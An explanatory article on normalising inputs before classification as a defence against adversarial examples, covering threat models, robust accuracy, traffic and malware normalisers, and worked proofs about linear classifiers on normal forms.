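# Normalising inputs before classification as a defence against adversarial examples

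## Classifiers, attackers and maps applied to the input

Normalising inputs before classification is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The defender chooses a fixed map, applies it to every input, and gives the classifier only the result. If the map works, it removes the attacker's alteration or stops it from affecting the label. The approach does well on some program-analysis tasks, where people can state exactly which alterations leave a program's behaviour unchanged. It has done badly on photographs, where attacks that take the map into account have broken most proposed defences.

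A classifier is a function F that takes an input x and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "benign" for a program file. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each number that describes the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a label from the sign of the total. For example, the input to a linear virus detector could be a checklist of system calls (functions that an operating system offers to programs), with a 1 for each call that a file uses and a 0 for each that it does not. If call A has weight 2, call B has weight 0 and the constant is −1, a file that uses A scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the detector labels it malicious.

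Now suppose that A and B do the same job. The virus writer replaces A with B, which leaves the file's behaviour unchanged but lowers the score to −1 and changes the label to benign. The altered file is an adversarial example. A map that rewrites every B as an A before the detector runs would undo the swap. Giving A and B equal weights would also have worked here, but for some problems no linear classifier on the raw inputs withstands the attacker, while one on the normalised inputs does.

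Attacks on images usually change pixel values in ways a person would not notice. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of a slightly modified picture of a dog that a model confidently classifies as a cat. Researchers usually limit the attacker by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one coordinate of the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale of each colour value.

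The feasible set S(x) contains every input the attacker may turn x into. For an image with budget ε, it is the set of all z whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. A virus writer has no such limit, since a virus can be heavily rewritten and still work. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the feasible set by a relation, a set of pairs (x, z) where the attacker may change x into z in one step. A relational adversary may take any number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker changes a "for" loop into a "while" loop, then replaces the printing command printf with its equivalent cout, then replaces 0 and 1 with "false" and "true". All four versions of the program, including the original, do the same thing and belong to the original's feasible set.

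### Clean and robust accuracy

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) write T for the map applied to an input x before the classifier F, so the defended system predicts F(T(x)). The defender applies T to every input because they do not know in advance which ones carry an attack. Such maps are appealing largely because they tend to be simple, take little compute, and can be added in front of an existing classifier.

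Two numbers describe how well the system performs. For an input x with true label y, drawn at random from the data,

clean accuracy = Pr[ F(T(x)) = y ]

robust accuracy = Pr[ F(T(z)) = y for every z in S(x) ]

The attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so S(x) contains x, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A defender needs both figures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and mistakes on attacked inputs do little harm.

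Clean accuracy is easy to estimate from a sample of labelled inputs. Robust accuracy is much harder to estimate because the classifier must be correct for every z. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 values, so there may be as many as 17 to the power 3,072 images to check. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that the exact check is computationally intractable in general. Random trials are a poor substitute because they can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

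Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search through S(x) for an input that the system gets wrong. Suppose the system labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the attack finds a damaging change for 30 of those 90. Accuracy under this attack is 60%, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 60%. It may well be lower, since the attack may have missed damaging changes to the remaining 60 images. If a better attack breaks another 25, the upper bound drops to 35%, although the system has not changed.

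Accuracy under a particular attack is thus only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly run attack gives a needlessly high one. According to *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defended image classifiers, a poor choice of step size or number of iterations can make a model appear more robust than it is. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

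### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one that benefits them, such as "benign" for a virus. The feasible set defines the attacker's capabilities. Chen and colleagues distinguish three types of attacker by their knowledge. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to F and read its outputs, a grey-box attacker knows F but is unaware of T, and a white-box attacker knows both.

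An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Against a pre-processing defence, the attacker searches for inputs that F gets wrong after T has been applied. Many attacks on images rely on gradients, which indicate how small changes to each pixel would raise the classifier's error. Some maps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient, so a standard attack fails on them even though the damaging inputs still exist. An attacker who understands the map can search for those inputs in another way.

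Carlini and colleagues argue that tests with non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use, and that researchers should assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They allow a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A fixed map has no such key, so the defender has nothing to replace once its design leaks.

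Recent measurements support the strict view. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the map, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The sample was only 60 pages, but the uncertainty intervals do not overlap. Tests by a defence's inventors are not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents successful attacks on thirteen published defences, all of which had included robustness evaluations. The gap between unaware and adaptive attackers can be small, though. When Wang and colleagues normalised program code, the better of their two models scored 73.7% against an unaware attacker and 71.2% against an adaptive one who used only edits that the normaliser covered.

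Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their model parameters, and they expect query limits to stop most black-box attacks. They take transfer attacks most seriously. In these, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it to the real one just once. Across nine attacks and 181 models, they found that attackers did better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Hiding whether a model has a defence can therefore help. The benefit for defended models was fairly small on average. Against defended models on CIFAR-10, even the least effective defended substitute did 4.61 points more damage than undefended ones. Secrecy may be worth having as an extra layer, but a score measured against an attacker who is unaware of the defence applies only while the defence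 remains secret.

### What the map is supposed to do

Designers have built T for quite different purposes. A normaliser maps all inputs that the designer regards as equivalent to one representative, their normal form. The map that rewrites B as A is a small example. If every input in S(x) has the same normal form, F receives that form whatever the attacker does, so the prediction cannot change. This holds for any F, even against an attacker who knows everything. It is hard to find a map that covers all of the attacker's moves without also merging inputs that should have different labels. Wang and colleagues observe that a map sending every input to the same constant is perfectly robust but useless.

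Other maps aim only to shrink the perturbation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and adversarial noise consists partly of fine detail. Rounding pixel values to a few levels removes any change too small to push a value over to the next level. The designer hopes that T(z) will land close to T(x), but close is not the same as equal. The defence then works only if F gives nearby inputs the same label, and the existence of adversarial examples is a reason to doubt that it will. (Rounding can also act as an exact normaliser, if the pixel values in the data happen to lie well away from the points where rounding switches levels.)

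A more ambitious aim is to restore a plausible clean input. *DRIFT* (2025) calls this generative purification and distinguishes it from fixed transformations such as JPEG. Its example is DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a system that has learned to turn noise into realistic images, to make an input more like ordinary data. Such a map can in principle remove perturbations that its designer never listed. But it may also turn the altered dog into a convincing cat, in which case the classifier will still be wrong.

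### Adversarial training as the usual comparison

The most widely studied alternative leaves the inputs alone and changes the classifier. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training example, trains the classifier on the attacked version with the correct label, and repeats this as the classifier changes. Formally, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

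max over z in S(x) of ℓ(F_θ(z), y)

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and keeps 75.28% under a standard set of attacks; the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. For programs the method is harder to apply, because the developer has to search through a vast number of possible rewrites at every round of training. Normalise-and-predict, the approach of Wang and colleagues, avoids that search by minimising the ordinary loss on normal forms. A developer can also combine the two methods, normalising some of the attacker's moves and training against the rest.

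### Origins in network security and virus scanning

Normalisation as a defence began in computer security. A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic into a site and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, showed how an attacker can evade such a system by sending ambiguous traffic. In their example, the attacker sends two conflicting versions of each letter in a four-letter text, which the receiver might read as "root", "nice" or a mixture of the two. Some computers keep the version that arrives first and others keep the later one, and the monitor cannot determine which the victim will keep. Their solution was a traffic normaliser, a device placed ahead of the monitor that could, for instance, overwrite later versions with the first, so that monitor and victim both received the same text, "noct" in this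 example. Other researchers had the same basic idea at about the same time and called their device a protocol scrubber.

Handley and colleagues identified more than 70 such normalisations, and they assumed an attacker who had the detector's source code. They also found drawbacks. Raising the number of network hops that a packet may still travel removes one ambiguity, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on that number. Their traffic normaliser had an advantage over a map in front of a classifier, because it changed what both the victim and the monitor received and so made the two agree. The map changes only the classifier's copy, so the designer has to be right about which inputs are equivalent.

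Virus scanners had a similar problem. They searched files for byte sequences typical of known viruses, and virus writers disguised their code by reordering, compressing or encrypting it, or by inserting junk instructions with no effect. *Malware normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, 2005), a technical report, described a program that undoes these disguises, and *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2007) gave a fuller account. Undoing a disguise does not always recover the original. Suppose a virus contains the instruction "add 1", and its writer expands this to "add 1, subtract 1, add 2, subtract 1". Removing the first two instructions as junk leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while removing the last three leaves "add 1". Both results are correct, so the program must consistently produce one of them, which serves as the normal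 form for every disguised variant. The scanner's byte sequences must therefore also come from normalised viruses, since the original may never appear in the program's output.

Normalisation greatly improved detection by commercial scanners. With the heaviest junk insertion, it raised the detection rate of Sophos Anti-Virus from 7.5% to 100%. However, Christodorescu and colleagues had designed their program to reverse these disguises, and recognising junk code is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. They acknowledged that their program might miss junk that contained loops.

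Two members of that group, Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha, later helped bring the idea to machine learning. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) cited traffic normalisers as a precedent and applied normalise-and-predict to identifying who wrote a piece of source code. The 2022 paper added malware detection. A trained classifier replaced the scanner's byte sequences, and for the same reason as before, it had to learn from normal forms rather than the original files.

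## A problem that a linear classifier solves only after normalisation

Giving two interchangeable system calls equal weights protected the earlier virus detector without a map, but equal weights are not always enough. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues prove that for some families of classifiers and some relations, a member of the family is robustly accurate on normal forms although no member is robustly accurate on the raw inputs (Proposition 2). Their proof is a single example, Claim 1, which uses linear classifiers on five-bit inputs.

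### The example and its proof

Call the bits x1, x1', x2, x3 and x4, and suppose that each records whether a program uses a certain system call. The calls x1 and x1' do the same job. An attacker whose program uses at least one of them may switch to the other or use both, but may not drop the job altogether, add it to a program that lacks it, or touch the other three bits. The correct label is 1 if at least one of these conditions holds:

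- x2 and x3 are both present
- x1 or x1' is present, and so is x2
- x1 or x1' is present, and so are x3 and x4

Of the 32 possible inputs, eight use neither x1 nor x1'. The attacker cannot change these, so each forms its own equivalence group. The other 24 form eight groups of three, which makes 16 groups in all. The label depends only on whether the job gets done, so all inputs in a group share the same label, and perfect robust accuracy is possible in principle.

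A linear classifier has weights w1, w1', w2, w3 and w4 and a constant b, and predicts 1 when the score is positive. Wang and colleagues pick out five inputs that it has to get right:

| Calls present | Label | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| x2, x4 | 0 | w2 + w4 + b < 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | w2 + w1 + b > 0 |
| x1', x2 | 1 | w2 + w1' + b > 0 |
| x1, x1', x3 | 0 | w3 + w1 + w1' + b < 0 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 1 | w3 + w4 + w1 + b > 0 |

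The first and third conditions together require w1' > w4. The last two require w1' < w4. No weights can do both, so no linear classifier gets all five inputs right. (The second condition gives w1 > w4, which the contradiction does not need.)

Without normalisation, a linear classifier gives x1 and x1' separate weights. Each weight must be large enough to tip the score when the other call is absent, so a program that uses both has the same action counted twice. In an even smaller example, which is not in the paper, a detector should flag any program that opens a user's files, through either x1 or x1', and then either encrypts them (x2) or deletes them (x3). It must flag {x1, x2} and {x1', x3}, but not {x1, x1'} or {x2, x3}. Each pair of programs uses each of the four calls once, so the scores in each pair, including the constants, add up to the same total. That total would have to be positive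 for the first pair and negative for the second, which is impossible.

Real programs have far more than five features. *Robustness against Relational Adversary* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, covers that case by adding the contribution of all other features to the constant. The contradiction remains as long as those features are the same across the inputs compared.

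### The same problem after normalisation

The normaliser replaces x1 with "x1 or x1'" and removes x1'. Removing a bit has the same effect on the score as setting it to 0, so every program that does the job is scored as if it used x1 alone. Wang and colleagues give weights of 0.4 for the merged bit, 0.7 for x2, 0.5 for x3 and 0.2 for x4, with a constant of −1.

They state that these weights classify every input correctly but do not list the cases. The table below lists them, with one row for each group. Its last two columns, which are also additional calculations, show how two linear classifiers score the raw inputs. The first classifier uses the same weights and gives x1' a weight of 0. Its column shows the score after the attacker has replaced x1 with x1'. The second has weights of 0.2 for x1, 0.2 for x1', 0.85 for x2, 0.5 for x3 and 0.35 for x4, again with a constant of −1. Its column shows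 the range of scores that the attacker can produce.

| x1 or x1' | x2 | x3 | x4 | Label | Score on normal form | First raw classifier, after the swap | Second raw classifier, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
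| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.20 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.80 to −0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.45 to −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.30 to −0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 (wrong) | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 (wrong) | 0.05 to 0.25 |
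| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

On normal forms the score has the right sign in all 16 rows, and the attacker cannot move an input from one row to another.

### How much the map gains

Claim 1 does not specify which inputs occur in the data, and its meaning depends on this. If all 32 inputs occur, a linear classifier on the raw bits makes mistakes even without an attacker. The case is more interesting if ordinary programs use x1 and never x1'. A linear classifier can then label all 16 clean inputs correctly, as the first raw classifier in the table does. Training on those inputs would not have led it to put any weight on x1'. Under attack, it labels only 13 of the 16 correctly, because three malicious programs evade it by using x1' instead of x1.

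A developer who knows about the swap can get most of this benefit without a map. Raising only the weight of x1', from 0 to 0.35, keeps clean accuracy at 16 out of 16 and lifts robust accuracy to 15 out of 16. The second raw classifier also reaches 15 out of 16, though its one mistake is on {x2, x4}, an input that the attacker cannot alter. By Claim 1, no linear classifier on the raw bits can get a perfect score, so 15 out of 16 is the best possible if the groups are equally common. The gap is wider if the data contain only the four groups that produce the contradiction, in equal numbers. The best raw classifier then scores 75% and the normalised one 100%.

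With the weight of 0.35, the raw classifier's only remaining mistake is to flag harmless programs that contain x3 and use both x1 and x1'. A virus writer who wants to evade detection gains nothing from this. The example therefore works only if some harmless programs mix the two calls or an attacker tampers with them to cause false alarms.

Proposition 2 shows only that such problems exist, but we can count them for five bits with one interchangeable pair. The 16 groups can be labelled in 2 to the power 16, or 65,536, ways. A linear classifier on normal forms can reproduce 1,882 of these labellings, which is the known number of linear rules on four bits. Checking them by type of rule shows that 1,378 also have a robustly accurate linear classifier on the raw inputs and 504 do not. The map is therefore essential for about 27% of the rules that are linear after normalisation. We can infer little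 about real tasks from this share, because their labels are not drawn uniformly from all possible rules.

Experiments on real data do not settle whether a linear classifier needs normalisation in practice. Wang and colleagues built a malware detector that merged nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls with the same "or" rule, but it passed the result to a neural network with three hidden layers, so their experiment did not test a linear classifier. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, had earlier proposed the same merging for spam filters, where a spammer can replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling. Merging often did much better than two existing defences on the Enron emails, but relatively poorly on another collection, Ling-spam. They also trained a linear classifier on the unmerged features against simulated spammers, and it beat the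 alternatives on all three datasets. These spammers, unlike a relational adversary, could make only a limited number of changes and queries, but a raw linear classifier that takes substitution into account may still be good enough in practice.

### Which representative the map returns

The designer of a normaliser can choose which member of a group is its normal form. This choice doesn't affect robustness, but it can determine whether a linear classifier can solve the remaining problem.

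The choice of representative is harmless when a linear classifier is already robustly accurate on the raw inputs. Such a classifier gives every member of a group the same label, so normalising to any member leaves its predictions unchanged. Similarly, if an imperfect classifier is correct on every member of a particular group, it will be correct on that group's representative. Adding such a normaliser therefore cannot lower an existing classifier's robust accuracy, as long as the attacker can reverse every move.

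In Wang and colleagues' example no such classifier exists, and the choice matters. Consider a normaliser that makes these three replacements:

- programs with the pair and x2 become {x1', x2}
- programs with the pair and x3 become {x1, x1', x3}
- programs with the pair, x3 and x4 become {x1, x3, x4}

Every group still has a single normal form, so robustness is unaffected. But these three normal forms and {x2, x4} are the four inputs that produced the contradiction, so no linear classifier can label them all correctly. The "or" rule avoids the problem because it treats the pair the same way whatever the other bits are, so the pair always adds the same amount to the score. Always using x1' alone, or always using both bits, would work equally well.

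A more flexible classifier does not have this difficulty. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) studies normal forms for symmetries, such as the rotations of an object, and proves that using such a form loses nothing if the function applied afterwards can be anything. An unrestricted function can look up the right label for each form, whereas a linear classifier needs the forms to be linearly separable by label.

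The arrangement may also affect how many training examples a classifier needs. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) compare ways of normalising a number t when t and −t are equivalent. One method returns |t|. A discontinuous alternative returns |t| when |t| is above 1/2 and −|t| otherwise, so it sends inputs just above and just below 1/2 to opposite sides of zero. If the data are clustered around 1/2 and −1/2, the alternative's normal forms take up as much room as the raw inputs, and the bound on the classifier's error on new data is no better than without normalisation. These results are upper bounds, which Sverdlov and colleagues say may not be tight, so they do not prove that the discontinuous map performs worse. But they give a designer a reason to prefer a normaliser that gives similar inputs similar normal forms.

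### Where the complexity goes

The whole system F(T(x)) is non-linear even though the classifier F is linear, because "x1 or x1'" is not a weighted sum. It would therefore be misleading to say that normalisation lets a linear classifier solve a non-linear problem. A single threshold unit can compute "x1 or x1'" by checking whether x1 + x1' − 0.5 is positive, so the system is equivalent to a tiny neural network with one hidden unit. A developer could have used that network on the raw inputs instead.

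A normalisation map that returned the correct label would make every problem trivially linear, but writing it would require already having solved the problem. Proposition 2 avoids this triviality because its map does not depend on the labels. Someone who knew only that x1 and x1' are interchangeable could write it, and the same map works for all 65,536 ways of labelling the groups.

This restriction must also cover the choice of representative. Suppose the map returned x1 alone for malicious programs that do the job and both bits for harmless ones. It would still always pick a member of the right group, but x1' would indicate whether the program was malicious, and a large negative weight on it would classify those programs perfectly.

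Separating the normaliser from the classifier simplifies training. If clean programs never use x1', ordinary training gives the small neural network no example to learn the "or" from, even though the network can represent it, so the developer would have to add attacked examples. With a normaliser, the developer builds knowledge of the attacker directly into the map, and training only has to find the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simpler classifier may also need fewer examples.

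### Problems where robustness needs a more complex classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had already asked whether standard classifiers are fragile because they are too simple. Other researchers had suggested that a robust classifier takes more data or computation to learn. Nakkiran considered a third possibility, that the robust classifier itself must be more complex no matter how it is obtained, and constructed two problems where this is true.

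In the first example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single coordinate predicts y barely better than a coin toss, but when n is large, the sign of the coordinates' sum is almost always right. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to 1/2. The sum is typically about 0.02n in the direction of y (the paper has 0.01n, a slip that does not matter here). The attacker can move it by 0.5n, so the classifier nearly always fails.

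Different weights do not help much. For any linear classifier, the attack lowers the score in favour of the correct label by 1/2 times the sum of the absolute weights, while the average score is at most 0.02 times that sum. Nakkiran proves that the error rate under attack stays above a fixed level however large n is. A classifier that uses only one coordinate resists the attack, since a change of 1/2 cannot make +1 negative, but it is right only 51% of the time. Using more coordinates improves clean accuracy but also gives the attacker more coordinates to change.

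Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 removes the attack completely, so the sum is as accurate under attack as on clean data. The gain is much larger than in the five-bit example, and again the map does not use labels. A similar step can reduce how much training data is needed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a related model with binary coordinates, in which linear classifiers need many examples to become robust. If the inputs are thresholded first, a linear classifier can become robust from a single example.

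Nakkiran conceded that the first problem might be "unsatisfying", since the more complex classifier only rounds its input, and built the second to show that an easily computed map is not always available. In the second problem, z is a string of n random bits, and g is a function that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can predict noticeably better than guessing. The input is the pair (ε·g(z), z) and the label is g(z). On clean data the first coordinate reveals the label. An attacker with budget ε can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier exists but has to compute g from z, which takes exponential time.

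If ε is below 1/2, a normaliser for this problem is easy to write, since it only has to set the first coordinate to 0 and round the others. Every classifier placed behind it is robust, but none that runs in a reasonable time is accurate, because the first coordinate was the only easy way to predict the label. More generally, a fast normaliser and a fast classifier together form a fast classifier, so Nakkiran's bound applies to them. He admits that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic version could use a function that is hard only for neural networks of a certain size. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) contains a less extreme construction, in which a linear classifier is accurate on clean data but a robust classifier has to use non-linear features.

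*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to problems that look easier, in which a linear classifier separates two classes perfectly on clean data and the classes lie further apart than the attacker can move an input. The paper proves that some of these problems still require a neural network exponentially large in the number of input dimensions d to achieve low error under attack on new data. Fitting N training examples robustly takes only about N times d weights, so a network may look robust in training and fail on new data. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a size exponential in k is sufficient, though in the worst case it is also necessary. These limits also apply to pre-processing whenever a small network can carry out the map, because the map and the classifier together then form another small network.

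The difficulty can also be the amount of data required. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a problem in which any learning algorithm needs a number of examples exponential in the data dimension to achieve robust accuracy better than chance.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow the boundary between two classes to have any shape. They prove that the distance between a robust classifier's boundary and the most accurate classifier's boundary is at most proportional to ε or to its square root, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier's boundary is. This fits Nakkiran's view that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy can come from the family of classifiers rather than the task. However, a small shift in the boundary can change many labels if many inputs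 lie close to it.

Evidence from trained image classifiers is mixed. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), more complex models tended to hold up better against four gradient-based attacks, but simpler models could do better against Pixle, which uses only the model's output scores. The gains against gradient-based attacks may come partly from making the attacker's search harder.

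## When a normal form guarantees robustness, and what it costs

In the five-bit problem the attacker could undo every move, so the designer could safely merge any two inputs that a move connected. Real attackers often have moves they cannot undo. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a finished program automatically, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code. When the attacker can get from one input to another but not back, the designer has to decide whether to merge the two, and either choice can reduce accuracy.

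### Feasible sets, groups and components

Take four programs p, q, r and s, and a relation consisting of the pairs (p, q), (q, p), (q, r) and (s, r). Each pair is an arrow from its first program to its second. The attacker may follow any number of arrows, or none.

The reflexive-transitive closure of the relation lists every pair (x, z) such that the attacker can get from x to z. "Reflexive" means that it includes staying put, as in (p, p), and "transitive" means that it includes routes with several steps, as in (p, r). The closure here has nine pairs, which give these feasible sets:

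- S(p) = S(q) = {p, q, r}
- S(r) = {r}
- S(s) = {r, s}

An equivalence group is a maximal set of inputs in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. The groups in this example are {p, q}, {r} and {s}. A connected component is a maximal set of inputs joined by arrows, regardless of the arrows' direction. All four programs belong to one component, even though the attacker can't turn p into s or s into p.

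### Two choices of normaliser

If a normaliser T gives every z in S(x) the same normal form as x, so that T(z) = T(x), it protects x whatever F is. The same kind of guarantee holds for symmetries such as rotation. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that a suitable normaliser gives any predictor the desired symmetry without a special architecture or more demanding training.

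The condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every classifier F. If some z in S(x) has a different normal form from x, some classifier labels the two forms differently, and an attacker can change its prediction by replacing x with z. A particular F might still give both forms the same label, but then the protection depends on F, and someone has to check that F provides it. In either case, the prediction is stable but may be wrong.

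A system is robust at every input only if it gives the same label to both ends of every arrow. In the example, p must have the same label as q, q the same as r, and s the same as r, so all four programs need the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a normaliser in 2020 that returns one fixed member of each connected component, which makes any classifier that takes its output robust at every input.

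Wang and colleagues' 2022 normaliser merges less. It uses one fixed member of each equivalence group as the normal form, so p and q share a normal form while r and s keep their own. An attacker gains nothing by swapping p for q but can still turn p into r, and whether this changes the prediction depends on F.

### Why merging groups preserves the best robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues accepted this gap because of Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper. The theorem states that at least one labelling of the inputs achieves the highest possible robust accuracy and gives all members of each equivalence group the same label. A classifier that sees only normal forms can reproduce that labelling, so merging groups does not lower the best achievable robust accuracy.

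The proof starts with a classifier that has the highest robust accuracy. If it labels p and q differently, the proof changes its label for q to match p. An attacker who can reach either program from some input can reach both, so the original classifier was already failing on that input. For every other input, the attacker cannot reach q, so the edit has no effect. The edit therefore cannot lower robust accuracy, and repeating it makes the labels agree within every group.

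This argument requires all labelling functions to be available. Changing a linear classifier's answer on only one input usually makes it nonlinear, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear classifier can reach the best robust accuracy after normalisation. In the five-bit problem, the best robust accuracy is 100%, but with a poor choice of representatives no linear classifier can reach it.

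Linear classifiers still have the weaker guarantee that normalising never lowers an existing classifier's robust accuracy. With the 2022 normaliser, this holds even when some moves are one-way. An attacker who can turn x into z can also turn x into z's normal form, so if F is correct on everything in S(x), it labels that form correctly. Clean accuracy can still fall, because F may label x correctly but x's normal form incorrectly.

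### Three patterns of cost

Wang and colleagues distinguish three patterns in a relation, which differ in how much accuracy robustness costs.

If the attacker can turn x into z and both have the same label, a robust classifier loses nothing by treating them alike.

An attacker can sometimes move in both directions between inputs with different labels, even if every move preserves what the program does. This is possible because a classifier sees only a description of the program, which can contain clues unrelated to its behaviour. In an example from Wang and colleagues, some file-compression tools look just like ransomware to a detector, so the tools' makers agree to add a meaningless pattern to distinguish them. The pattern identifies harmless files in clean data, but a ransomware writer who learns of it can copy it, and the makers of harmless tools may later drop it.

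Suppose 60% of files are ransomware without the pattern and 40% are harmless tools with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. Merging the two kinds of file lowers clean accuracy to 60% but raises robust accuracy to 60%, the highest that any classifier could achieve here.

**One-way moves from one input to two with different labels.** Code injection can produce this pattern: x might be an abstract function, and z1 and z2 two versions of it with different purposes. The 2020 normaliser merges all three. With that normaliser, the best robust accuracy is

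the sum, over all components C, of the largest value over labels l of Pr[ x is in C and y = l ]

The classifier gives every input in a component that component's most common label, so it misclassifies the inputs with other labels. Wang and colleagues also prove that adding a move to the relation can never raise the classifier's accuracy. Adding a move lowers the accuracy when it joins two components whose most common labels differ.

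In their numerical example, x makes up 0.02 of the data, and z1 and z2 make up 0.49 each. A classifier that labels z1 and z2 correctly but fails on x has a robust accuracy of 0.98. Full merging achieves only about half of that. They give 0.49, which is correct if x has its own label, but the figure is 0.51 if x shares a label with z1 or z2.

The 2022 normaliser keeps all three inputs separate because the attacker cannot reverse either move. Keeping them separate is better here, but not when x is common. The table adds a second case, and x has the same label as z1 in both. "Ordinary training" means a classifier that labels all three clean inputs correctly.

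| Shares of x, z1 and z2 | Robust accuracy, component merged | Robust accuracy, groups merged and ordinary training | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

In the second case, the attacker can turn 90% of the data into z2, which the ordinary classifier correctly gives a different label. Theorem 1 still holds, because a classifier behind the 2022 normaliser could give every input the same label as x and reach 0.95. Ordinary training does not favour that classifier, because it performs worse on clean data.

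### One-way moves without merging

A malware detector needs to be robust in only one direction. An attacker wants to turn a flagged file into one that passes, but has little reason to turn a harmless file into one that the detector flags. Gimenez and colleagues therefore require only that if the detector flags a program, it also flags everything that the attacker can turn that program into.

The one-way rule is much looser than full merging. The four programs p, q, r and s can be labelled in 16 ways. Full merging allows two of these labellings, all malicious or all harmless. The one-way rule allows five, including the one where r and s are malicious and p and q are harmless.

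Gimenez and colleagues satisfy the rule by combining features that the attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections in a file, with a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. The attacker therefore cannot lower the score by adding to the file. They also prove a converse, that every detector that is robust in this sense can be rewritten as a pre-processing step followed by a monotone classifier. The proof constructs the pre-processing step from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so developers who don't have such a detector cannot use the proof to find the step.

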